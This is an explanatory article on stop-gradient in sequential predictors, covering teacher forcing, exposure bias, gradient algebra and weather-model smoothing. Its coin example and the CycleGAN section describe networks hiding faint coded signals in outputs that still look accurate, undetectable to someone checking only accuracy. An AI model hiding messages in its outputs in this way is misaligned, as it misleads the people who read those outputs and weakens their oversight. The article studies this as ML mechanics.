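# Stop-gradient on a sequential predictor's own outputs

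## What is fed back, and what does stop-gradient do?

A sequential predictor forecasts a series one step at a time, making each prediction from the values before it. Once the measured values run out, it uses its own earlier predictions in their place. For example, a weather model given Sunday's temperature forecasts Monday's, then uses that forecast as an input to forecast Tuesday's. Training can adjust the Monday forecast only to match Monday's temperature, or also to improve the Tuesday forecast. Applying a stop-gradient to the Monday forecast is the usual way to exclude the second aim.

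Real weather models feed back far more than one number. The global model in *Learning to Advect* (Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2026) predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current state and the one before it, so in a long forecast each output is used as an input twice. Similarly, physics simulators feed back flow fields, video generators feed back stretches of video, and language models feed back words.

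### Losses, gradients and rollouts

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. At each step, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the true value, for instance by squaring the difference. The total loss for a two-day forecast is Monday's loss plus Tuesday's. The gradient of that total gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the total would rise as that parameter increases. Training then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

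Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient. It starts at the loss and works backwards through the calculation, multiplying the derivatives of the operations it passes. When the calculation is a chain of time steps, the same procedure runs from each step to the one before it and is called backpropagation through time. Long chains take a lot of memory. *Learning from Predictions* (Vlachas and Koumoutsakos, 2023) describes the usual way to reduce this, which is to go back only a fixed number of steps and ignore everything earlier.

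The developer separately chooses what the model receives as Monday's temperature during training. One option is to supply the true Monday value from the archive when the model forecasts Tuesday. Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this teacher forcing. In their definition, quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*, a "teacher signal" replaces the network's actual output in the computation that follows. This is like an exam in which the examiner marks part (a) and then gives the correct answer for use in part (b). The alternative is a rollout, in which the developer runs the model for several steps on its own outputs, as it will run in use, and scores each step.

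### Why train a model on its own outputs at all

Teacher forcing takes little compute and gives the model sensible inputs early in training. But the model reads only real data during training, and in use it must read its own predictions once the real data runs out. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) calls this mismatch exposure bias. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) describes how one early mistake can put the model in a situation it never met in training, where it is more likely to make another.

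Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, write the growth of error in a weather model as a recurrence. For small errors it comes to:

`error now ≈ A × previous error + new error`

Here A is the model's sensitivity to its input, or how much the forecast changes when the input changes slightly. In chaotic systems such as weather, repeated multiplication by A typically enlarges an error. Suppose A is 1.2 and every daily step adds half a degree of error in the same direction. The error is then 0.5 degrees after one day and about 6.5 degrees after seven, compared with 3.5 if the daily errors only added up.

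Long forecasts lose accuracy partly because next week is harder to predict than tomorrow, with or without feedback. To separate this effect from feedback, Cai and Lin also made long-range forecasts in a single pass, with no intermediate output to feed back, and the error grew much more slowly. They then trained a small classifier to tell the model's one-step forecasts from real weather states. It succeeded almost every time, although the maps looked alike. The model's inputs are therefore already unfamiliar at the second step, before any large error has built up.

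Training a model on its own outputs helps. Cai and Lin fine-tuned a weather model on its own one-step forecasts, and its average error in seven-day temperature forecasts for a region around Taiwan fell from 3.03 to 2.61 degrees. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical study of AI weather pipelines, calls fine-tuning on multi-step forecasts critical for models that forecast the medium range step by step.

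However, it matters when a model starts training on its own words. Bengio and colleagues trained image-captioning models and scored them by BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions. Pure teacher forcing scored 28.8. A schedule that began with true words and gradually mixed in the model's own scored 30.6. Training on the model's own words from the start scored 11.2, presumably because an untrained model's words are noise. A control that mixed in random words scored 29.2, so part of the gain seems to come from training on bad inputs of any kind.

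Exposure bias matters more for some tasks than for others. Vlachas and Koumoutsakos found that training on the model's own outputs gave no significant benefit for two simple series but improved long-term forecasts of a simulated flow past a cylinder. Researchers disagreed for years about the size of the effect in language generation. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats teacher forcing as the cause, "if any", and exposure bias as the symptom. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) gives the problem a measurable definition and finds that teacher-forced language models do accumulate errors.

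None of this requires a gradient through the outputs. A model can train on its own forecasts while treating them as constants, as Cai and Lin did.

### The operation itself

Stop-gradient, which programmers also call detach, passes a value forward unchanged and sends back a gradient of zero. The documentation of JAX, a library for numerical computing, gives the example of x² at x = 3, which has the value 9 and the gradient 6. With a stop-gradient around x, the value is still 9 but the gradient is 0, because the differentiation treats x as a constant. In the PyTorch library, the equivalent is *torch.Tensor.detach*, a method called on a number or array, whose result "will never require gradient", according to its documentation.

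The toy model below forecasts temperature in a two-day rollout. It has a single parameter, w, and multiplies each day's temperature by w to forecast the next day's.

```python
import torch

w = torch.tensor(0.9, requires_grad=True)
sunday = 20.0                               # measured
monday_true, tuesday_true = 18.0, 17.0      # from the archive

def total_loss(cut):
    monday = w * sunday                     # forecast: 18.0
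    fed_back = monday.detach() if cut else monday
    tuesday = w * fed_back                  # forecast: 16.2
    return (monday - monday_true)**2 + (tuesday - tuesday_true)**2

for cut in (False, True):
    loss = total_loss(cut)
    grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, w)
    print(f"loss {loss.item():.2f}   gradient {grad.item():.1f}")

# loss 0.64   gradient -57.6
# loss 0.64   gradient -28.8
```

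Both runs forecast 18.0 degrees for Monday and 16.2 for Tuesday, and both have the same loss, but their gradients differ by a factor of two. A larger w would have raised the Tuesday forecast directly, in the second multiplication, and indirectly, through a higher Monday forecast. The full gradient, computed without the detach, includes both effects. The detached gradient omits the indirect effect, which runs along the feedback path, the route by which an earlier output, used as an input, affects a later prediction and its loss.

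*How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) interprets stop-gradient by labeling each occurrence of the parameters in the loss as free or frozen, giving both kinds the same value, and differentiating only with respect to the free ones. In the toy model, Tuesday's forecast is w × w × 20, and stop-gradient freezes the w that produced Monday's forecast.

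Shen and colleagues stress that the resulting update direction is in general not the gradient of the displayed loss, and may not be the gradient of any function. Ordinary gradient descent with small enough steps reduces the function it is applied to. Updates with a stop-gradient have no such general guarantee and can in bad cases cycle forever, although Shen and colleagues also prove convergence for several widely used objectives.

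Stop-gradient and teacher forcing are easy to confuse because both keep Tuesday's loss from adjusting Monday's forecast through its value. Teacher forcing changes the input by replacing the model's forecast with the true value, 18.0. Stop-gradient keeps the forecast as the input, including any error, and changes only the backward calculation.

### Four routes from an early step to a later loss

An early step can affect a later loss through its output's value and through other paths, and a detach blocks gradients only on the path where the developer places it.

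Monday's forecast enters Tuesday's calculation as a number, and detaching that number stops the gradient from flowing back through it. In language models, the gradient is usually blocked there already, because picking one word from a vocabulary is a discrete step with no useful derivative. Bengio and colleagues note that they could have sent a gradient back through the sampled word, but left this for future work. In one of their baselines, Ranzato and colleagues let the gradient through by feeding back a weighted blend of the most probable words, which makes the input a smooth function of the earlier prediction.

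Many models also pass along internal results that are not forecasts. A recurrent network carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the series so far. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a KV cache, which stores keys and values from earlier steps for later steps to read. For recurrent networks, Vlachas and Koumoutsakos write the influence of one hidden state on the next as a sum of two terms, one through the output that returns as an input and one through the hidden state directly. Teacher forcing removes only the output term. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) could therefore ask, in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, whether language models prepare for later words even though training supplies every true word. They cut the hidden-state route by blocking the gradient from each position's loss to the hidden states at earlier positions.

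In video generators the two routes partly overlap. The generator produces a block of video, processes the finished block once more, and writes the result into the cache, so later blocks receive the output through the cache. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) describes the common practice of detaching both the reused video and its cache, so that gradients pass only through each block's local calculation. A developer can instead detach the finished block before the cache-writing step and still let later losses train how the model writes to the cache. *dKV Forcing* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that restore gradients to the cached context from a method that sends them back through the generated video itself.

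| What the developer does | Gradient through the output's value | Gradient through hidden states or cache |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full rollout, no detach | yes | yes |
| Teacher forcing, no detach | no, a true value takes its place | yes |
| Detach the output before reuse | no | yes |
| Detach the hidden state or cache | only where the output also returns as a separate input | no |
| Detach both | no | no |

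Shared parameters connect the steps whichever option the developer chooses from this table. In the toy model, both forecasts use the same w. Monday's forecast was exactly right, so its loss contributes nothing to the detached gradient, and the full -28.8 comes from Tuesday's error. An update with a step size of 0.0005 raises w from 0.9 to 0.9144 and Monday's forecast from 18.0 to about 18.3 degrees. The next update will include a term from Monday's loss that lowers w, and training settles on a compromise between the two days' errors.

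The same thing happens in large models. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) points out that in video generators with a detached cache, training still changes how the model writes the cache, because the same parameters also generate the video, but the later losses provide no gradient to show whether that change helps. Cai and Lin produce their practice inputs with a frozen copy of the model, but in use the fine-tuned model also makes the first forecast, so fine-tuning still changes the inputs to later forecasts. Only separate parameters for each step would prevent this.

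The remaining feedback route runs outside the model. A published forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which changes the conditions under which the next forecast is made. A temperature forecast has almost no such effect. Backpropagation normally has no derivative for what depositors do, so stop-gradient has no gradient to remove here, and the forecast still influences the depositors.

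A physics simulator that runs a conventional numerical solver between one network output and the next is a small-scale analogue. List, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics*, observe that a solver without derivatives acts in the backward pass like an operator that returns a zero gradient. The forward pass is the same as with a differentiable solver, so the later loss still depends on the network's output through the result the solver returns.

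For Monday's forecast, the developer can choose whether to let the gradient through the feedback path, and the forecasts won't show which option a given training step used. Suppose 18.0 degrees is the best estimate for Monday, but 18.5 would lead the model to a better forecast for Tuesday. With a full gradient, training can trade some accuracy on Monday for accuracy on Tuesday, while a detached gradient does not count that benefit. The developer has to decide whether training should make an output only as accurate as possible, or also useful to the steps that read it.

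## How does a later loss change an earlier prediction?

Differentiating through the feedback path during training adds a term to the gradient. This term can move the earlier prediction away from the best estimate of its own target, and how far it moves depends largely on what information is available to the later step.

### Splitting the gradient

Let m1 and m2 be the two forecasts, y1 and y2 the true values, and θ the model's parameters. The same model f makes both forecasts:

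```
m1 = f(x, θ)
m2 = f(m1, θ)
L  = L1(m1, y1) + L2(m2, y2)
```

The chain rule splits the gradient of the summed loss into three terms:

```
dL/dθ =  dL1/dm1 · ∂m1/∂θ               own loss of step 1
       + dL2/dm2 · ∂m2/∂θ               own loss of step 2 (m1 constant)
       + dL2/dm2 · ∂m2/∂m1 · ∂m1/∂θ     feedback path
```

For the two-day temperature model, the first line is zero because Monday's forecast was right. Tuesday's forecast was 0.8 degrees too low, so the second line is 2 × (-0.8) × 18 = -28.8, and the third is 2 × (-0.8) × 0.9 × 20, which also happens to be -28.8. Detaching Monday's forecast removes only the third line.

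Two of the lines act through m1, and together they come to:

```
(dL1/dm1 + dL2/dm2 · ∂m2/∂m1) · ∂m1/∂θ
```

A detached gradient has only the first part of the bracket. If the model can set m1 freely, training then settles on the forecast with the lowest expected first loss, which for squared errors is the mean of y1 given the input. With the full gradient, training settles where the whole bracket averages zero, which is usually a different forecast. They differ because a loss curve is flat at its minimum. Moving m1 away from the mean by a small amount δ raises the expected first loss by only δ², while the second loss changes roughly in proportion to δ. A shift of 0.01 raises the expected first loss by 0.0001 and might lower the second loss by a hundred times as much. So unless the feedback term is zero at the mean, some shift away from the mean always lowers the total loss.

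### Longer rollouts

With more steps, each loss sends a term back to every earlier forecast. List and colleagues write out this sum for physics simulators, and in the notation above it is:

```
dL/dθ = sum over all steps s, and all steps j up to s, of
        dLs/dms · J(s) · J(s-1) ··· J(j+1) · ∂mj/∂θ

J(i) = ∂mi/∂m(i-1)
```

The last factor is the direct effect of the parameters on forecast j, with that step's input held constant. Each J is the model's sensitivity to its input at one step. For a model that outputs many numbers, J is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. When j equals s, the term contains no Jacobians and is the step's own-loss term, the only kind of term that the detached gradient keeps.

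A rollout of 10 steps has 10 own-loss terms and 45 feedback terms. List and colleagues conclude that the part of the gradient a detach removes grows with the square of the rollout length, while the part it keeps grows linearly. In chaotic systems, the individual feedback terms also grow, because the product of Jacobians grows. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026), a study of neural models of an oil field, notes that this product can explode if the Jacobians' norm is above 1 and vanish if it is below 1. If the state is a single number and J = 1.2 at every step, a term that travels back 20 steps is multiplied by about 38; if J = 0.8, it shrinks to about 1% of its size.

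The gradient term from a distant loss can be large without being useful. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Distant Gradients Need Not Be Reliable*, split each later error into a part that is predictable from the preceding forecast (the signal) and a remainder that is not (the noise). The same Jacobians multiply both parts, so any amplification increases the noise along with the signal. In a simulated system where the researchers knew the true proportions, gradients from distant losses grew even as the share of signal in them fell.

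Vlachas and Koumoutsakos see an advantage in the extra factors. In a recurrent network, the layer that turns the hidden state into a forecast appears in the product only when the network uses that forecast as an input. Later losses then train the layer for repeated use, which teacher forcing doesn't do. Vlachas and Koumoutsakos argue that this omission is a main reason teacher-forced networks drift into unrealistic patterns in long forecasts. They also describe short-term and long-term accuracy as conflicting objectives, even for linear models.

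### A forecast that carries a message

The conflict is easiest to see when an earlier step has information that a later step needs. Suppose a fair coin sets a context c to +1 or -1, and only step 1 receives c as input. The first target, y1, is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to c. The second target equals c.

Step 1 outputs m1 = a·c. Step 2 receives only m1 and outputs m2 = w·m1. Training adjusts a and w to minimise the sum of the two squared errors and a penalty of 0.01·w². Developers often add penalties like this to discourage large parameters.

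Knowing the coin flip c doesn't help predict y1, so the best first prediction is 0 whichever way the coin lands. But if step 1 always outputs 0, step 2 gets no information about c.

Averaged over the coin and the noise, the losses are:

```
first loss   = average of (a·c - y1)²  = 1 + a²
second loss  = (a·w·c - c)²            = (a·w - 1)²
total        = 1 + a² + (a·w - 1)² + 0.01·w²
```

At a minimum, the derivatives with respect to a and w are both zero:

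```
for a:   2a + 2w·(a·w - 1)       = 0
for w:   2a·(a·w - 1) + 0.02·w   = 0
```

The second forecast falls short of its target by e = 1 - a·w. The first equation becomes a = w·e and the second 0.01·w = a·e. Substituting the first into the second gives 0.01·w = w·e², so either w = 0 or e = 0.1, since e = -0.1 would need a negative w². With e = 0.1, a·w = 0.9 and a = 0.1·w, so w² = 9, which gives w = 3 and a = 0.3. Flipping both signs gives an equally good solution.

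The first forecast is now +0.3 or -0.3, although the best estimate is 0. Step 2 triples it to +0.9 or -0.9, close to the true ±1. The first loss rises from 1 to 1.09, and the second falls from 1 to 0.01. Including the penalty of 0.09, the total is 1.19.

Setting a and w both to zero also solves the equations, with a total of 2, but it is not a minimum because raising both by a small amount lowers the loss. Training that starts from small random values therefore moves away from it.

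If m1 is detached before step 2 reads it, the derivative with respect to a loses its second part, which ran through the feedback path, and only 2a is left. Training therefore brings a to 0. The equation for w then reduces to 0.02·w = 0, so w goes to 0 too. Both forecasts are 0 and both losses are 1.

| | a | w | First loss | Second loss | Total with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
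| Full gradient | 0.3 | 3 | 1.09 | 0.01 | 1.19 |
| Detached gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At a = 0.3 and w = 3, the first step's own loss contributes +0.6 to the gradient for a, and the feedback path contributes -0.6. Inserting a detach at that point would remove the -0.6, and a would start to shrink.

The example also shows what Shen and colleagues meant by an update that is not the gradient of any function. For a true gradient, differentiating the a-component with respect to w gives the same result as differentiating the w-component with respect to a. With the detach, the results are 0 and 4·a·w - 2.

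### Smaller penalties, smaller deviations

Repeating the algebra with a general penalty λ in place of 0.01 gives e = √λ, a² = √λ - λ and w² = 1/√λ - 1. As the penalty falls, a shrinks towards zero while w grows to compensate:

| Penalty λ | a | w | First loss | Second loss | Forecasts needed to detect the bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.09 | 0.01 | about 180 |
| 0.0001 | 0.099 | 9.95 | 1.0099 | 0.0001 | about 1,600 |
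| 0.000001 | 0.032 | 31.6 | 1.001 | 0.000001 | about 16,000 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.010 | 100 | 1.0001 | 0.00000001 | about 160,000 |

The last column gives the number of forecasts that someone checking only accuracy would need before the average excess loss, compared with a constant forecast of 0, reaches twice its sampling error. In the bottom row, the first loss is only 0.01% above its minimum, yet m1 still reveals c completely. Good accuracy at the first step is therefore weak evidence that the output contains only a forecast. In this toy model, anyone who printed the forecasts would see two values instead of one. A deviation of 0.01 spread across a weather map would be much harder to spot, and researchers have found faint signals of this sort in trained networks.

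The penalty can also be interpreted as limited precision in what step 2 reads. Random noise with standard deviation 0.1, added to m1 on its way to step 2, would raise the expected second loss by exactly 0.01·w². With less noise, a smaller deviation in m1 would be enough. With no penalty and exact arithmetic, there is no best solution, because a smaller a and a larger w would always be slightly better. A nonlinear step 2 wouldn't need a large w, since it could recover c from the sign of m1 alone.

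Control theorists have studied a closely related problem since 1968, when Witsenhausen found a two-stage control problem in which a nonlinear strategy beats every linear one (*The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, 2010). The first controller can adjust the state of a system, at a cost. The second observes the adjusted state through noise and tries to cancel what is left. In *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, Grover and Sahai (2010) point out that the first controller's actions both reduce the immediate cost and communicate through the system to reduce a later one. A good strategy is to round the state to widely spaced values, which the second controller can tell apart despite the noise. Grover and Sahai welcome this communication because only the total cost matters in their problem, but a forecaster whose users read m1 as a forecast has a reason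 to object to changing m1 to reduce a later loss.

Developers sometimes want this training signal. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) connects one agent's output to another agent's input during training and backpropagates the recipient's error through the message to train the sender. The message has no target of its own, so there is no forecast to distort. In the coin example, the later loss can distort m1 because m1 has to be both a forecast and a message.

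### When both gradients lead to the same forecasts

Suppose step 2 also receives c directly and outputs w·m1 + v·c. Setting v to 1 and the other two parameters to 0 makes the first forecast 0 and the second perfect. The total loss is then 1, the lowest possible, because the noise in y1 always contributes 1. Training with the detached gradient leads to the same solution. In a real model, a hidden state or a longer window of past data can supply the information that c provides here.

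*Sequence Modeling*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*, considers networks in which each step passes only its output to the next. It argues that these outputs are unlikely to contain the information about the past that later steps need, because training pushes them towards their targets. This describes the detached version of the coin example, where a is 0. The full gradient can supply the missing information, but only by altering the outputs.

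The gradients also agree when a model predicts a deterministic system perfectly. Every term in the sum is multiplied by the error at some step, so if all the errors are zero, both gradients are zero, however large the Jacobians are. List and colleagues caution that no learned model matches its target exactly, so for real simulators the gradients agree at best approximately.

Noise alone need not make training with and without the stop-gradient reach different parameters. Take a series in which each value is A times the previous one plus fresh noise, and a model that multiplies its input by w. At w = A, the two-step forecast error consists entirely of noise that arrived after the rollout began. This noise is unrelated to the starting value, so the feedback term averages zero. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues,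 2026) proves more generally that, for stable, fully observed linear systems, training on either one-step errors or whole-rollout errors recovers the true parameters given enough data. With limited data, one-step training is at least as accurate, because the rollout loss accumulates noise from several steps. The paper's one-step models train on true inputs, but in the scalar example a detached rollout also leaves w = A unchanged on average.

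Engineers faced the same question long before deep learning, when fitting models to measured industrial processes. *Pseudo-linear regression identification based on generalized orthonormal transfer functions* (2018) explains that one of their methods, pseudo-linear regression, ignores how the model's inputs depend on the parameters being estimated. When those inputs include the model's own past outputs, this amounts to a detach. Vau and Bourlès (2018), in *Some remarks on the bias distribution analysis of discrete-time identification algorithms*, show that the method does not in general reach the minimum of the squared prediction error. In the case they work through, it cannot reach that minimum if the model cannot represent the true system. The method instead minimises a differently weighted error that heavily penalises misfit at high frequencies, and they find that it gives better results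 there. So a detached gradient can have advantages besides approximating the full gradient with less compute.

### What drives them apart

Hidden information can distort a forecast even without an explicit coded message. Suppose a city's daily temperature, measured as a deviation from normal, has a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next, but sensor noise accounts for a fifth of the variance in the readings. The correlation between readings is then 0.72 one day apart and 0.648 two days apart. If a model forecasts each day by multiplying the previous value by w, its first-day forecast is best with w = 0.72. Its second-day forecast multiplies the original reading by w², which is best at 0.648, so w would have to be about 0.805, and no single w is best for both days.

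Training on one-step errors gives 0.72. A two-day rollout gives about 0.78 with the full gradient and about 0.77 with a detach. The detach undoes only about a quarter of the shift here because both steps share w. The coin example had separate parameters for its two steps, so a detach could restore the first forecast completely.

The shift does make later predictions more accurate. Somalwar and colleagues study a system with two variables, where the model receives only noisy measurements of one. In the true system, the influence of the present eventually fades by 10% per step. In a model trained on one-step predictions, it fades by only 1% per step, which makes long forecasts very inaccurate. They prove that when part of the state is hidden, training on the rollout loss gives a long-run error over the whole rollout that is no higher than with one-step training and can be lower.

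Limited capacity has a similar effect. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) considers a linear model that forecasts from the last two values with coefficients b1 and b2. Applying it twice gives a two-step forecast with coefficients b1² + b2 and b1·b2. The paper shows that for any two-step linear forecast, some choice of b1 and b2 matches it, so applying the model twice doesn't restrict the forecast at the second step. However, unless the model has the right form for the data, the best pair for two steps is generally not the best pair for one.

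Applying a nonlinear model twice can produce forecasts that a single application cannot. Adding a product of the two inputs to Green and colleagues' model gives the two-step forecast five kinds of terms instead of three. In a test on electricity data, a network with only two hidden units, applied twice, predicted the second step better than an equally small network trained to predict it directly, though its results varied more between runs. The networks applied twice were trained on one-step errors. Training with the full gradient could also adapt the first output to serve as an intermediate result in calculating the second, making it less accurate as a forecast.

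Forecasting an average can also cause errors in the next prediction. Suppose tomorrow's wind is equally likely to be +1 (from the west) or -1 (from the east), and the energy of the next day's waves equals the square of the wind. The best wind forecast is the average, 0, which gives a predicted wave energy of 0, but the true energy will be 1 either way. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that feeding forecasts back into a nonlinear model gives biased results even with unlimited data.

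If step 2 has to keep the squaring rule, which is correct for measured winds, the full gradient moves the wind forecast to 0.71 or -0.71. The first loss rises from 1 to 1.5 and the second falls from 1 to 0.25. The new forecast is a better input for the squaring rule but contains no information about which way the wind will blow. With a stop-gradient, the wind forecast stays at 0. It would also stay at 0 under the full gradient if step 2 could learn a separate rule for forecast inputs, because step 2 would then output 1 every time.

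### Fixed targets

In all these examples, the feedback path changes the second forecast but not the second target. The coin lands before the model outputs anything, and the temperatures are already in the archive. The full gradient can therefore reward an output for helping the model predict a given future, but not for making the future itself easier to predict. That would require the output m1 to affect the target y2, as when depositors respond to a published forecast that their bank will fail.

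## Has such training been seen to change what outputs mean?

Researchers have found a hidden message in a network's intermediate output, but in image translation rather than forecasting. Weather models trained on long rollouts produce smoother maps, though the choice of loss function explains most of the smoothing. Some language models take their own output vectors back as input. These vectors have no training target of their own, so later losses largely determine what they contain.

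### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN is a 2017 method for translating images from one style to another without matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turns a photograph into a map, and a second turns the map back into a photograph. A discriminator, which is a network that learns to tell real maps from generated ones, provides a loss on the generated map. A reconstruction loss penalises any difference between the original photograph and the rebuilt one.

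This is a loop of two stages, not a time series, but the gradients flow as they do in a two-step rollout because the loss at the second stage also adjusts the first stage's output.

The photographs rebuilt from the generated maps were nearly identical to the originals, even for photographs that the networks had not seen in training. A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, such as the colour of roofs and the position of trees, so the rebuilt photographs should have had many details wrong. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof was reproduced exactly, although the map showed the roof as plain grey. When Chu and colleagues raised the contrast of the generated maps, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked empty.

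They then tested whether the second network relied on this pattern. Adding random noise to the map with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the rebuilt photograph. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint, fine-grained pattern rather than the visible map.

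In another test, Chu and colleagues pasted a tree onto a grass field in two places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the photograph rebuilt from it showed both trees. But adding a change to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code for a tree depended on its surroundings.

They also used gradient descent to find a faint alteration to almost any map that made the second network output a photograph of their choice. The alteration needed became smaller as training went on, much as the signal in the coin example shrinks when the second step can multiply it by more.

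The reconstruction loss for a photograph can reach the first network only through the map, so that loss is the natural explanation for the pattern. But Chu and colleagues did not train a version with the map detached, so how much the gradient contributed is unknown. An image network's output often contains faint traces of its input anyway, and the second network could have learned to amplify those traces without sending any gradient back.

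The discriminator also constrains the output less than a forecaster's loss does. It penalizes a map only for looking unrealistic, whereas a weather model's loss compares the forecast with a specific value at every point, so any deviation from the best estimate raises the expected loss. Chu and colleagues propose giving the map an extra channel where the network could store the missing detail openly. In the coin example, passing the coin's result directly to the second step has the same effect.

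### Why weather maps lose detail

Weather forecasts from neural networks tend to look blurred, with storms that are too weak and fronts that are too gentle. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, explain this with a short calculation. Take some feature of the weather that varies with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecast of it that varies with a standard deviation of s and has a correlation of r with the truth. Then:

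```
expected squared error = s² + 1 - 2·s·r
```

The expected squared error is lowest at s = r. If the feature is only partly predictable, with r = 0.6, a forecast with realistic variation (s = 1) has an expected error of 0.8, and a damped one (s = 0.6) has 0.64. When a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, squared error penalizes it twice, once for the storm it missed and once for the storm that never came. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and it makes a weak, spread-out storm the safer forecast.

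Small features are harder to predict than large ones, especially several days ahead, so they are blurred the most. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, compare this blurring to averaging an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The blurring does not require a feedback path, because a model that forecast the fifth day in a single pass would also produce it.

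Training on rollouts adds these long-range targets to the loss. *GraphCast* (2022) reports early measurements on the Google DeepMind model of that name, which forecasts in six-hour steps. Its developers trained it on rollouts of up to 12 steps, or three days, with gradients flowing back through the whole rollout. They compared versions trained on shorter rollouts, and for each one fitted a filter that blurs the forecasts by the amount that minimises the squared error. The filter generally helped only at lead times beyond the length of the training rollout, so up to that point the model had apparently already learned to blur by about the right amount. Longer rollouts still gave lower long-range errors after filtering, so the models had learned more than blurring.

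Later work found the same tradeoff. In *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (Subich, 2024), fine detail faded further as GraphCast's training was extended to longer forecasts, but what remained matched the real weather better. *Analyzing and Exploring Training Recipes for Large-Scale Transformer-Based Weather Prediction* (2024) found that after multi-step fine-tuning, surface winds were blurred and ensemble members differed too little from one another, although the ensemble forecasts became more accurate. *AICON* (2026) reports that a 52 km version of AICON, an operational global model, lost so much detail when fine-tuned on eight three-hour steps that its developers trained the full-resolution model without any rollouts.

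### Separating the loss from the gradient

When a developer moves from one-step training to a rollout with the full gradient, the loss starts to include uncertain long-range targets, and later losses start to adjust earlier outputs. Either change could remove detail.

Most of the evidence points to the loss. GraphCast already smoothed fine features during its one-step training, before there was any feedback path. Subich and colleagues then changed the loss and kept the rollouts. For a single feature with r held fixed, the squared error above splits into two parts, and their adjusted loss alters the second:

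```
squared error = (s - 1)² + 2·s·(1 - r)
adjusted loss = (s - 1)² + 2·max(s², 1)·(1 - r)
```

In the squared error, the second part shrinks as s shrinks, which rewards damping. In the adjusted loss, it stays the same for any s below 1, so the best s is 1 no matter how poor the correlation is. The full version applies this adjustment separately at each spatial scale.

Subich and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast with the adjusted loss, first on single steps and then on rollouts of up to 12. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the natural variability at a wavelength of about 1,250 km. The retrained model kept realistic variability down to about 160 km, below which it produced too much. Because one wavelength marks too little variability and the other too much, their ratio is only a rough measure of the improvement. Still, the difference is large, and extra training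 can't explain it, because the same fine-tuning schedule with ordinary squared error left the forecasts blurred.

Other groups have since tried to preserve detail by changing the loss. *FastNet* (2025) reports much less blurring after a similar change during fine-tuning, but errors a few percent higher. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) presents two alternatives for the final stage of training: the adjusted loss to keep fine detail, or rollout training to reduce long-range error.

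Smoothing can occur without a gradient through the feedback path, as it did in Aurora, a weather model from Microsoft. In Aurora's rollout fine-tuning, only the last step receives a gradient, so later losses cannot adjust earlier outputs through their values. The forecasts still changed, and *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) likens the difference between the model with and without this fine-tuning to the difference between an ensemble average and a single forecast. When a step's input is an imprecise forecast and its target is uncertain, a damped output is best for that step's own loss.

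| Model | Gradient through earlier outputs | Loss | Fine detail in long forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphCast | yes | squared error | lost below about 1,250 km |
| GraphCast, retrained by Subich and colleagues | yes | adjusted loss | mostly kept, down to about 160 km |
| Aurora after rollout fine-tuning | no | absolute error | reduced, as in an ensemble average |

After training on 12-step rollouts, the retrained GraphCast was slightly too smooth at intermediate scales, which the loss doesn't obviously explain. Subich and colleagues speculate that rollout training gives each forecast two objectives, to be accurate and to be a good starting point for the next step. The second objective is the feedback term in the gradient. They did not test this idea, but suggest future work with a replay buffer, which stores earlier model outputs and uses them as starting points for training.

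It isn't clear that the feedback term should make forecasts smoother. It could, if small features tend to grow into large errors at later steps and removing them early gives a lower total loss. But in the previous section's wind example, the full gradient moved the forecast away from the average, which is the opposite of smoothing. Blurred maps are therefore a poor test of whether later losses have distorted a forecast.

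No weather study appears to have trained one model twice on the same rollouts, with and without a stop-gradient, and compared the detail in the forecasts. *VeinCast* (2026) and *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) describe weather models trained with detached rollouts, while the model in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) was trained with gradients through up to eight steps. These models also differ in design and other aspects of training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the gradient's effect.

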